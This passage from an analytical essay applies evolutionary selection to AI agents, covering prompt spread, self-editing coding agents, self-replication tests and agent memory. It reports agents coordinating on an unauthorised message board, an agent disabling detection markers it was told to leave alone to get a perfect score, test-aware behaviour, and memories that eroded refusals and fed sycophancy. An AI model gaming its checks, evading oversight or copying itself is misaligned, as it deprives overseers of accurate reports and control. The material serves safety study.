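Conversation cannot have sustained the spread. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post and only about 6% replied to another comment, so the average comment received about 0.06 replies. That is far below the one working copy a text needs to keep spreading. The distinctive content of a thread also faded quickly. Li measured its half-life as 0.58 replies in threads that people had started and 0.72 in autonomous ones, so about 30% and 38% of it remained after one reply.

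New posts offer a much better route. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through newly posted material, and one post can reach thousands of agents. If 2,000 agents read a post and one in a thousand repeats it in a form that still works, R is 2. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) questions whether activity on the site is social at all, but finds that short paths connect agents across the whole network, which is enough for a text to travel far.

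*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis of Moltbook in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes. Upvotes aren't copies, but if posts were copied in proportion to their upvotes, the opportunity for selection would be at least 8.3. A trait with a correlation of only 0.1 with upvotes would then average about 0.29 standard deviations higher among the copies than among the original posts. Luck or early timing could explain much of the inequality in upvotes.

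### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, agents picked up habits from one another through a channel nobody had intended them to have. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, and each was supposed to work alone. Some found that they could leave messages on a server that supplied software, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there.

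The habit of beginning messages with "zz" spread to nearly the whole board. The usual tool for reading the server listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so these messages came first. METR suspects that the agent that started the board took the idea from an existing entry that happened to begin with the same letters. The prefix is a simple example of a self-spreading variant, because agents are more likely to imitate a message they see first. Once every message began with "zz", the prefix no longer gave any of them an advantage.

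Personal mailboxes had a less direct history. On 9 July, an agent created a directory where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too long. Others began to use its mailbox. The first clear case of copying that METR found came later, when an agent inspected a mailbox seven minutes after it was created and explicitly adopted the "new convention". That agent's own mailbox eventually held 124 entries. METR's automated count linked 19,504 messages to mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

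Some findings and practices outlasted the agents that produced them. An agent with little of its budget left wrote up its findings for a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct much of the group's work. On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, agents began to sign messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had published keys by the end of the day. METR saw that a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted signing from the first wave, although it did not investigate how far the practice went. The practice passed from one group of runs to the next through text, although the agents left no modified descendants.

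Other habits came back without copying. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh server, which it says erased the messages on an earlier board. Agents that started on 7 July set up new boards within about a day, although they could not have read the old messages. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one model, so they could easily arrive at the same solution separately. Training may also have made the habit more likely, because agents had been using unauthorised boards in training since May.

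The agents ran on the same model, which probably made copying easier too. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense alone, and suggests that their similarity gave them a shared context. If so, copying was unusually accurate, and a board shared by agents from many developers might pass on less. METR's reconstruction is also uncertain, because it relied heavily on AI agents to read records far too long for people to check in full.

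### What makes a text spread, and what stops it

Passing prompts between agents and users favours self-spreading variants more directly than the other practices covered so far. The text that people copy also influences whoever reads it, so a change of wording can immediately change how often a prompt gets copied. People usually choose a fork, by contrast, by its name or ranking before they see how it behaves. Users tested seeds for their ability to start more personas, and the "zz" prefix spread by making messages visible. Researchers have also shown in laboratory tests that some malicious prompts can make AI assistants pass them on.

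None of this establishes how large the advantage is, because the studies describe texts that had already spread, and none of them compared variants that differed in only one trait. An experimenter could post pairs of harmless prompts, identical except that one has a line inviting readers to share it, and count the copies of each. Usefulness may matter more than any such line, particularly for skills, which people install to get work done.

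Spread is also fragile when R is only slightly above 1. At 1.2, moderators can stop a text by removing just over a sixth of its copies before anyone reads them. After Moltbook's operators intervened, four accounts' share of activity fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. The site's owner can also change the rules at any time. Meta has owned it since March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by *Form Without Function* (2026). Moderation can also push a text to places where people are less likely to object to it. When ordinary Reddit communities removed posts about personas, users founded their own communities.

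A model update reduces fidelity, because the same text may no longer produce the same behaviour. Users also lose interest, and Lopez describes people who gave up their personas after catching them in an obvious lie. On Moltbook, 75.4% of the agents that Li first classed as autonomous disappeared from the later data.

A text can survive all of this in storage, in a spore or an archive, and start spreading again when conditions improve. Lopez also found many manifestos that their makers intended as training data for the next generation of models, which would build the text's effects into the models' weights. She recommends that developers remove such material from their data. It is unknown whether any of it has affected a later model.

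### Readings for prompts, skills and personas

| Reading | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | On Moltbook, the opportunity for selection is at least 8.3 if upvotes stand for copies. No study has compared how often people or agents copy otherwise similar texts. | Estimated for the opportunity; unknown for any trait |
| Speed | As little as seven minutes between the creation of a mailbox and its imitation on the July board; four hours or more between an agent's visits to Moltbook; unknown for seeds and skills | Measured on the board; known from the usual settings on Moltbook; unknown elsewhere |
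| Heritability | High for the wording when people paste it exactly. About 30% to 38% of distinctive content remains after one reply on Moltbook. It is unclear whether seeds pass on differences between personas or only trigger a tendency the model already has. | Estimated for replies; unknown for personas and skills |
| Traits favoured | Visibility, in the "zz" prefix, and the ability to start further personas, in seeds. Both are self-spreading. Spores help a persona persist, as a self-preserving variant would. | Observed in particular cases; unknown in general |

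## Agents that rewrite or copy their own code

People write most of the prompts and skills that agents use, but an agent that can program can also edit the scaffold it runs on and so write its own successor. Installing a working copy of itself on another machine is a separate ability. Neither ability requires the other, though discussions of self-replicating AI often conflate them. An agent can rewrite its program many times without leaving its owner's computer, and an ordinary computer worm can spread to thousands of machines without changing its code.

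### How the Darwin Gödel Machine breeds agents

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Nobody can supply such proofs for a real agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, relied on tests instead. Their system begins with a single coding agent, a Python scaffold around a language model whose weights never change. It then repeats five steps:

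1. **Choice of parent.** A program picks an agent from an archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children.
2. **Diagnosis.** Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. **Self-edit.** The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. **Test.** The child tries ten tasks from a programming benchmark. If it can still edit code, it tries fifty more, and the strongest agents go on to 200.
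5. **Retention.** Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. No agent ever leaves.

The odds in the first step depend on α, the share of test tasks an agent has solved, and n, the number of its children that can still edit code. Each agent gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total weight. The first factor is 0.5 for an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and 0.047 for one that solves 20%. The better agent is therefore about 10.5 times as likely to become a parent if both have equally many children. Each working child lowers a parent's weight, however, and after ten of them the better agent falls behind a childless rival that solves 20%.

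One run produced 80 new agents in about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the original. One useful early edit replaced a tool that could only overwrite whole files. The new tool could swap a single passage, and many later agents descend from the agent that made this edit.

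A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the selected agent scored 30.7%, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. Some shrinkage is normal when a search picks the best of many noisy scores, although the other tasks may also have been harder to improve on.

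Because the improvements are in the scaffold, people can move them to another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best scaffold from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original. The best scaffold from the Polyglot run depended much more on the model it had evolved with, gaining 16.5 points with o3-mini but only 1.3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements are general, which fits the SWE-bench result better than the Polyglot one.

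### Removing selection from the loop

The researchers also ran versions of the machine with one part changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the top scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive still has variation and heredity, but agents with good scores no longer produce more children. It gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. Another version kept the archive but had the original agent do all the editing, and its SWE-bench score rose by 19 points. Choosing among variants can therefore account for much of the improvement even if the editor never improves.

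Always picking the top scorer, the strongest possible selection, did about ten points worse than the full machine on SWE-bench. The winning agent's ancestry suggests why, since two of its ancestors scored below their parents but led to better agents later. Strong selection can still work, though. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a similar system called SICA, which promotes its best agent each time, went from 17% to 53% in 15 rounds on a sample of 50 SWE-bench problems. The exact gaps in the table are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full machine on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

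The full machine meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Its agents differ in their code, each child starts from a copy of its parent's code, and agents with better scores tend to have more children. This is still breeder selection, because people chose the benchmark, wrote the formula for picking parents and own the archive, and the agents cannot edit any of these. The archive is the kind of lineage record that Rana and Singh ask for. Zhang and colleagues promised to release it with their logs, so other researchers could use the scores of parents and children to estimate heritability.

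### A perfect score for deleting the evidence

One agent gamed the scoring criterion even though the researchers controlled it. When its input is very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes writes out a tool's result without running the tool. Zhang and colleagues used the machine to breed agents that avoid this fault, scoring each one from 0 to 2. The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If those markers appeared in text the model had written, a detector flagged the result as invented.

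Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits. It had removed the code that added the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left the code visible.

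In Harris's terms, this agent got its fitness from f_D, the part of fitness that comes from misleading evaluators. In the main experiments, an agent with a perfect score cannot become a parent, because it has nothing left to improve. If the same rule applied here, this agent left no descendants, but one that cheated slightly less successfully could have left many.

Cheating was also possible in the main experiments, because the prompt for o1 included the private tests for the failed task and o1 could have passed on hints about the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and code changes by hand and saw no agent that had memorised solutions.

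### Successors in 2026

Later systems change how the machine chooses parents, how it edits them or how it judges the result. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its own results and those of its descendants. In Harris's model, a program with high fitness can still produce a poor lineage, which is a reason to rate agents this way. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 80, while agent B solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 40 of 80. In total, A's line has 32 successes in 100 attempts and B's has 48, so the machine is more likely to choose B as a parent.

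In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents can borrow from other lineages. When an agent fails a task that a relative from another lineage has solved, it compares the two attempts and adds the missing behavior to its own code. It can also compare its own failures on different tasks to narrow down the fault. Suppose a task depends on five features of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. Picking a feature at random has a 20% chance of finding the fault. If a second failed task shares only two of those features, and the same fault caused both failures, picking between those two raises the chance to 50%.

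This method raised the Polyglot score of a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing its weights. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% for the Huxley machine and 78.3% for the Mendel machine, but the two used different language models, so the scores don't show which method is better. Liu and colleagues find that borrowing helps selection produce improvements faster in this system, although it tangles ancestry, which Boudry and Friederich expected to weaken natural selection.

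In the original machine, people wrote the procedure o1 used to look for improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure part of the code that agents can edit. Some agents added a persistent memory and a record of past performance. Their improved procedures also helped in fields where they had not evolved. For example, procedures that evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots produced better graders of Olympiad mathematics. People still set the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. A preliminary experiment let the system try to improve that rule too.

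Other designs change the evaluation. AIDE², also covered in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, which should make some kinds of cheating harder. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, cited in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), evolves the evaluators together with the agents. Users of such a system have less direct control over the criterion, because an agent's success may come to depend on evaluators that nobody designed.

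### Tests of self-copying

None of these systems has to find a computer for its successors, because the researchers provide one. To run a copy elsewhere, a system would have to obtain resources, get hold of a model's weights, start the copy on other computers, and keep it running there. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that measure these skills. They found that the five leading models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many components of it and were improving rapidly.

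AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that leading models did consistently well at obtaining computing power but struggled to start copies and to keep their access. It uses tests of these separate steps mainly to rule out replication, because a model that fails them probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to complete the full process. For example, a model that manages each of ten steps 90% of the time would complete all ten in only about 35% of attempts.

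Anthropic warned on 12 October 2026 that it expects small models to be able to replicate across internet-connected devices by the end of the year if they keep improving at their historical rate. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could already complete many of the steps but could not reliably combine them. Stronger models, such as GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests that lacked some of the usual security barriers.

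Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* describes two of the experiments. In one, a model coordinated the spread of another model to eight available machines in a controlled virtual network, in four of five trials. In the other, the researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Neither experiment showed a model spreading by itself on the real internet.

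Outside experts disagreed about how worrying this is. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Reuters that running a model on cheap televisions is not in itself a major threat. The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* reports that some experts think such models are too large to move efficiently and could not find enough computing power. In its post, Anthropic predicted "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", but said the prediction went beyond its experiments.

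### Why copying alone is not selection

Suppose a model copies itself exactly, and the number of copies doubles every three days. After a month there are about a thousand copies, but the population hasn't evolved, because there is no variation for selection to act on.

Differences between copies are more likely to come from an agent's notes and code than from its weights, because copying a weights file seldom alters it and training a model takes much more memory than running it. In one of Anthropic's tests, instances of a 9-billion-parameter model read notes left by earlier instances. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation.

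The notes made useful changes heritable, but this does not demonstrate selection, because a single chain of instances, each adding to the last one's notes, could improve in the same way. In the Price equation, that improvement belongs to the transmission term. Selection would begin if several chains had different notes and competed. If those success rates applied to making a copy, and each agent made one attempt per round, the number of agents with the better notes would multiply by 1.84 per round and the number of others by 1.45. After ten rounds, the ratio of the first group to the second would have grown about elevenfold.

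### A soup of 32-byte programs

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, built a simulated world where a program copies itself if its code happens to do so. They began with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each. In every round, each program has a 1 in 64 chance that one of its bytes changes at random. It then has to calculate a mathematical formula correctly for three inputs. Programs that fail have a 30% chance of interacting with another program, while those that pass have a 70% to 100% chance, depending on how few steps they need.

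In an interaction, the computer joins two programs into one block of 64 bytes, runs it and replaces each program with half of the result. No rule copies programs, so a program spreads only if its own instructions write its bytes over its partner's.

Programs that copied themselves emerged from the random bytes and took over. Programs that solved their tasks but could not copy themselves disappeared because the copiers overwrote them. The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later, a copier that needed only a few bytes replaced them. It tolerated mutations better and left room for code that solved the task. Rewarding solutions sped up this replacement, but it also happened without the reward.

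Cicala and colleagues also removed the instruction that the compact copier depended on, and closely related instructions. A different compact copier then evolved that depended on another instruction. It took over consistently only when solving tasks gave programs an advantage. Without that advantage, it had not fully replaced the older type after ten million rounds.

In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently during tests. Long calculations reduced a program's chances only if it made them during a test. One part of the simulated processor held the test input during a test, which was usually not zero, and always held zero during an interaction. The programs stopped early only when this value was not zero. They still gave correct answers, so stopping early saved computation rather than cheating the test. Since selection can make even a 32-byte program behave differently when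 tested, an AI system could come to do so without understanding that it is being tested.

Letting programs copy themselves did not make them better at their tasks. When the researchers had the system do the copying, programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation and solved more of the harder tasks. People who want useful software therefore have a practical reason, besides safety, to control the copying themselves. Competition can continue after one copier takes over. In *Computational Life* (2024), an earlier experiment of this kind, a copier quickly filled a whole grid but later diversified into types that kept competing.

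### Hardware, money and the step to ecosystem selection

Large models lack much of what made evolution possible in the soup. At 4 bits per weight, a 26-billion-parameter model takes up 13 gigabytes, about 400 million times the size of a program in the soup. Every program in the soup also automatically has a place to run, while the model in Anthropic's test needed 15 boxes costing a total of about $825. A thousand copies on the same kind of hardware would need 15,000 boxes.

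Copying would also be slow. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic as expecting "a doubling time of days". At three days per doubling, a million rounds, the length of a standard run in the soup, would take more than 8,000 years. But agents could need far fewer rounds, because they can edit their code with a purpose, while the soup depends on random changes to single bytes. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 20% to 50% with only 80 edits.

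Slow copying is also easier to contain. If copies double every three days, defenders can hold their number steady by removing about 21% of them each day. But if defenders keep missing one kind of copy, that kind will become more common, as the PNAS paper warns. Anthropic's worst case, "a swarm of different models deployed on different types of hardware", would include different kinds from the start.

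For self-copying to become ecosystem selection, agents would have to start altered copies without anyone's approval and keep them running without an owner's support. They would not necessarily have to break into anything. An agent that earned money could rent its computers. Suppose it earns e dollars a day, pays c for computing and needs K to start a copy. If it spends its whole surplus on copying, the time per copy is

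K / (e − c)

With e = 12, c = 10 and K = 20, an agent takes ten days to earn enough for a copy. A variant that earns 14 dollars a day takes five. If every copy earns as much as its parent, after thirty days one agent of the first kind becomes 8 and one of the second kind becomes 64.

A variant would spread more easily if it earned more, cost less to run, or kept more of its surplus. An agent that sent half its surplus to an owner would take twice as long to pay for each copy, so agents that sent nothing would come to outnumber agents like it, even if none had a goal of escaping its owner. These figures are invented, and real growth would soon slow as copies competed for the same customers. Hosting companies could also close accounts, and customers would still favour good work.

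Neither AISI's nor Anthropic's tests tracked a population of agents that covered their own costs and produced altered descendants. According to Financial Express, Anthropic said that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed in October 2026. If that is right, ecosystem selection among self-copying programs has so far occurred in simulations and not among AI agents on the open internet.

### Readings for self-editing and self-copying agents

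| Reading | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about 10.5 times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%, if both have equally many working children. No figure for agents that copy themselves to other machines. | Estimated from the machine's formula; unknown elsewhere |
| Speed | About eight hours per round in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which made 80 agents in two weeks, two at a time. Anthropic expects copies on cheap devices to take days to double. | Estimated |
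| Heritability | Probably high for code, since each child starts from a copy of its parent's. No published figure for how much of a parent's advantage in score its children keep. | Unknown |
| Traits favoured | High benchmark scores, including one obtained by disabling a detector. In the soup, the ability to copy, then compact and robust copying. No known self-preserving or self-spreading variant among self-copying agents in deployment. | Measured in experiments; unknown in deployment |

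## Persistent memory within one agent

In Anthropic's replication test, each instance of a model passed notes to the next, and success rates rose. Many agents keep such notes for their own later use. An agent with a memory can change its behaviour from week to week even though its weights and code stay the same and nobody copies it. Its memory gains and loses entries, and some entries lead the agent to write similar ones. The entries are therefore the competing units, and the agent that reads and writes them is their environment.

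### The memory cycle

Suppose a customer-service agent refunds an impatient customer, who then gives it a top rating. The agent writes a note that a quick refund worked, and a program stores the note with a list of numbers that represents the customer's request. When the next complaint arrives, the program compares it with the stored requests and puts the notes stored with the most similar ones into the agent's prompt. The agent reads about the refund, offers this customer one too, and writes a new note. Eventually the agent, a maintenance program or a user rewrites some notes, merges others and deletes the rest.

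| Step | What happens | Its part in selection |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent records an event or a lesson from it | Variation, because notes on similar events differ in content and wording |
| Storage | The entry stays in a file or database | Persistence without copying |
| Retrieval | A search puts a few entries into the prompt | Some entries get more chances than others to influence the agent |
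| Action and new writing | The agent acts on the entries and records the result | Heredity, if the new entry resembles those the agent has just read |
| Maintenance | Someone or something rewrites, merges or deletes entries | Differential persistence, plus changes to what the survivors pass on |

In the Price equation, deletion and unequal numbers of descendants belong to the selection term, while rewriting an entry belongs to the transmission term.

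Agent software varies in how much control it gives the model over this cycle. The system in *Prime Agent* (2026) stores facts as memories and keeps instructions, reusable procedures and descriptions of helper agents separately. The agent can create, read, update and delete all of them. An entry lasts for one session unless someone explicitly asks for a global one, which later sessions can also read. The software records the reason for each edit and can restore earlier versions. Since entries are usually text, people can move them to another agent by hand, as they did with the spores that restart a persona.

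### How fast an entry can multiply

Suppose that each time an agent retrieves an entry, it has a one-in-five chance of writing a new entry derived from it, and that maintenance deletes 5% of entries after each task. If the agent retrieves an entry in a share p of its tasks, the expected size of that entry's lineage changes with each task by a factor of

1 + 0.2p − 0.05

The number of copies of an entry stays constant if the agent retrieves it in 25% of tasks. At a retrieval rate of 30%, the number grows by 1% per task, or about 2.7-fold in 100 tasks. At 10%, it shrinks by 3% per task, to about 5% of the original number after 100 tasks. The ratio of the first lineage to the second grows 57-fold over those 100 tasks, although the agent never compares the two entries.

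These figures hold only if derived entries match new tasks as often as their source does. If half of them never matched a new task, the popular entry's lineage would also shrink, to about 13% after 100 tasks.

Growth also has to stop eventually, because a prompt has limited room. An agent that retrieves four entries per task writes 0.8 derived entries per task on average. Once the memory holds 16 entries, deletion also removes an average of 0.8 entries per task. The agent then retrieves the average entry in 4/16, or 25%, of tasks, which is the break-even rate. From then on, one lineage can grow only if others shrink.

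### Agents repeat what they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely agents follow their stored experience. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on networked devices. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following, and it supplies heredity for mistakes as well as for good solutions.

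They then varied what the agents could add to their memories. The hospital agent began with 100 records and worked through 2,392 questions, reading the four most similar records for each one.

| What the agent added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
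| Outputs close to the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are success rates. Storing everything made two of the agents clearly worse than storing nothing, and only the strict filter in the last row improved all three. That filter stood in for a human reviewer, but few deployed agents have such a reliable judge.

Scoring each correct answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0 gives an estimate of this filter's strength for the hospital agent. The average score before selection was about 0.39, with a standard deviation of √(0.39 × 0.61) ≈ 0.49. The filter kept only the correct answers, which score (1 − 0.39)/0.49 ≈ 1.25 standard deviations above the average before selection.

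To see how far errors spread, Xiong and colleagues also ran a version of the driving agent in which every retrieved record contained the correct path instead of the agent's own output. With no filter or a lenient one, the gap between the ordinary agent and the version with corrected records widened over time. With the strict filter, the gap closed, and the ordinary agent was slightly ahead by about the 2,000th task. A memory can therefore accumulate improvements, as Arthur's combination lock does, if there is a reliable way to identify correct records.

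### Useful entries or frequently matched ones

The same researchers tried two rules for deletion. One removes records that the agent has seldom retrieved in a recent period. The other waits until the agent has retrieved a record several times, then removes it if the tasks in which it appeared went badly on average. With the strict filter on additions, the hospital agent gave these results:

| Records removed | Records left at the end | Accuracy |
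|---|---|---|
| None | 1,012 | 38.9% |
| Seldom retrieved | 302 | 39.0% |
| Linked to poor results | 784 | 42.7% |
| Both kinds | 248 | 42.9% |

Removing seldom-retrieved records cut the memory by 70% but hardly changed accuracy, presumably because records the agent seldom reads have little effect on its work. If retrieval counts were normally distributed, keeping the top 30% would be selection with a strength of about 1.2 standard deviations. By the same calculation, removing the records linked to poor results was weaker selection, at about 0.4 standard deviations, but it raised accuracy by almost four points.

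Selection for usefulness depends on the judge. When a language model with little specialised knowledge judged the results, the same rule lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. Under the strict judge, the agents had followed the deleted records less closely than the surviving ones, even when the tasks were equally similar. Selection for good results therefore also favoured records that agents tend to imitate, which strengthens heredity.

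Some systems combine frequency and success in one score. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested a version of a method called AutoRefine, which stores skills and rates each of them by

score = (successes / retrievals) × log(1 + retrievals)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every two rounds, it deletes the fifth of the skills with the lowest scores. Suppose the agent has used one skill in 10 tasks, six of them successful. Its score is 0.6 × ln 11 ≈ 1.4. A skill from 100 tasks, 40 of them successful, scores 0.4 × ln 101 ≈ 1.8, so the formula can favour a widely matched skill over a more reliable one.

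When a task succeeds, AutoRefine also credits every skill in the prompt, of which there can be five. A useless skill can therefore score well because it usually appears beside a useful one. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, where a gene spreads because it is inherited along with a beneficial one. Skills retrieved fewer than three times are exempt from deletion, so a skill can also persist by matching almost nothing, though it then has almost no influence.

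### Rules that outlast their source

Wang and colleagues mainly studied what an agent should keep in memory. Their agents did household tasks in a text-based simulation, shopped on a simulated website and carried out school science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on other tasks.

| What the agent kept | Average success after ten rounds |
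|---|---|
| Records of what it did and how it turned out | 53.5% |
| Rules it inferred from such records | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with temporary rules for the current task | 59.9% |

These are averages over three models and three kinds of task. In a more direct comparison, agents inferred rules the same way but either discarded them after use or stored them. Discarding them was better in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points.

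Discarding a rule prevents the agent from passing it on directly, which was an advantage in these tests, probably because a rule has to suit tasks other than the one it came from. Suppose an agent finds a mug in a cupboard and concludes that mugs are always in cupboards. It searches cupboards in later tasks, sometimes successfully, and infers the same rule again from the records of those tasks. Deleting the original rule now leaves the records and the new rule in place. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Temporary rules can cause it too, since they also shape the records.

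The researchers looked for this pattern in their logs. They flagged a stored rule as harmful if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often in tasks where they had retrieved it. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged than rules with an unflagged parent, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. For a trait that an entry either has or lacks, this gap is the slope of a line fitted to parents and offspring, so it would correspond to a heritability of 0.55. However, this is the largest of six figures, the researchers don't say how many rules it is based on, and a hard type of task could make both parent and descendant look harmful.

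Selecting which rules to store can reduce the damage. When GPT-5.5 checked each new rule before storage, the success rate of a shopping agent that relied on stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to an agent that otherwise discarded its rules lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so even rules that a capable judge approves can do harm.

### Refusals, refunds and flattery

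Memory that people keep because it helps an agent with ordinary tasks can also change how the agent responds to harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work on the software faults in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarise its strategies. They then asked it for harmful code. Adding the strategies to its prompt lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the success rate of attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%.

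This looks like a correlated response, because the agent accumulated strategies for completing tasks and became less likely to decline them. But the baseline was an empty memory rather than an equal amount of neutral text, so the longer prompt may explain part of the change. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, refusals rose to 66.9%, recovering little more than a quarter of the loss.

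In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the agents' memories themselves. They prepared 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which the action that had worked before was wrong for the new request. One medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breaths. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose such actions in more than 60% of cases, and no model did so without the memories. The experiment did not measure how often memories become skewed in use.

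A longer simulation shows one way that can happen. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it associated refunds with high ratings. Because a single event could redirect the whole memory, chance may matter as much within one agent as among a handful of model lines.

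Approval from real users may have a similar effect. In its account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI said that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad increase. It gave no figures and did not explain the mechanism. Perhaps the chatbot notes that a user is proud of his business plan and so praises it, then notes from his warm reply that he likes encouragement. Users may also delete unflattering notes about themselves more readily than flattering ones. Flattering notes would then last longer, even if the chatbot wrote both equally often.

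### Rewriting a memory in the middle of a game

In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that plays Pokémon games and edits its own scaffold as it plays. It begins with little more than screen images, a text map and the game's buttons. At regular intervals, the model reviews its recent play for failures, such as walking in circles. It then rewrites its prompt, edits its helper agents, repairs its skills, and adds or updates memory entries. It also deletes helper agents it has not used productively and lowers the importance of memory entries about places it has left.

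With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent reached every tracked milestone in Pokémon Emerald at a median cost of $130. A version without the editing reached 98% of them for $215. During a run, the gap between the best navigation skills' routes and the shortest possible routes fell from nearly 50% to single digits. Much of this improvement came from repairs, which belong to the transmission term. Selection also played some part, since the model deleted unproductive helpers.

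The weaker Gemini Flash-Lite reached 20% of the milestones without editing and 3% to 13% with it. This is consistent with Arthur's error threshold, because a model that adds bad edits faster than it corrects them will lose its earlier gains.

An earlier run, in which people still supervised the scaffold, produced something close to a self-preserving entry. In August 2025, the agent kept overshooting the menu option it wanted. It deleted an old tool, wrote a new one and stored a note that it must use the new tool "as intended and trust its output". It then called the tool in the wrong format and made no progress for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. The formatting error alone could have caused the lack of progress, and the note protected the tool rather than itself. Still, a note like this could make an agent slower to give up on a broken tool.

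Wording that tells the agent to keep an entry helps the entry survive only if it influences what gets deleted. It might do so when a model chooses what to delete, but not when a rule simply counts retrievals. Suppose maintenance deletes 5% of ordinary entries after each task, but only 2.5% of those marked "important, do not delete". After 100 tasks, about 0.6% of the ordinary entries and 8% of the marked ones remain, a 13-fold difference. Such a mark is often justified, for example on a note about a customer's allergy, but it becomes a problem if the agent copies it into derived notes that don't need it. Researchers could measure the advantage by adding the mark to a random half of an agent's entries and counting how many in each half survive.

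### From one memory to many agents

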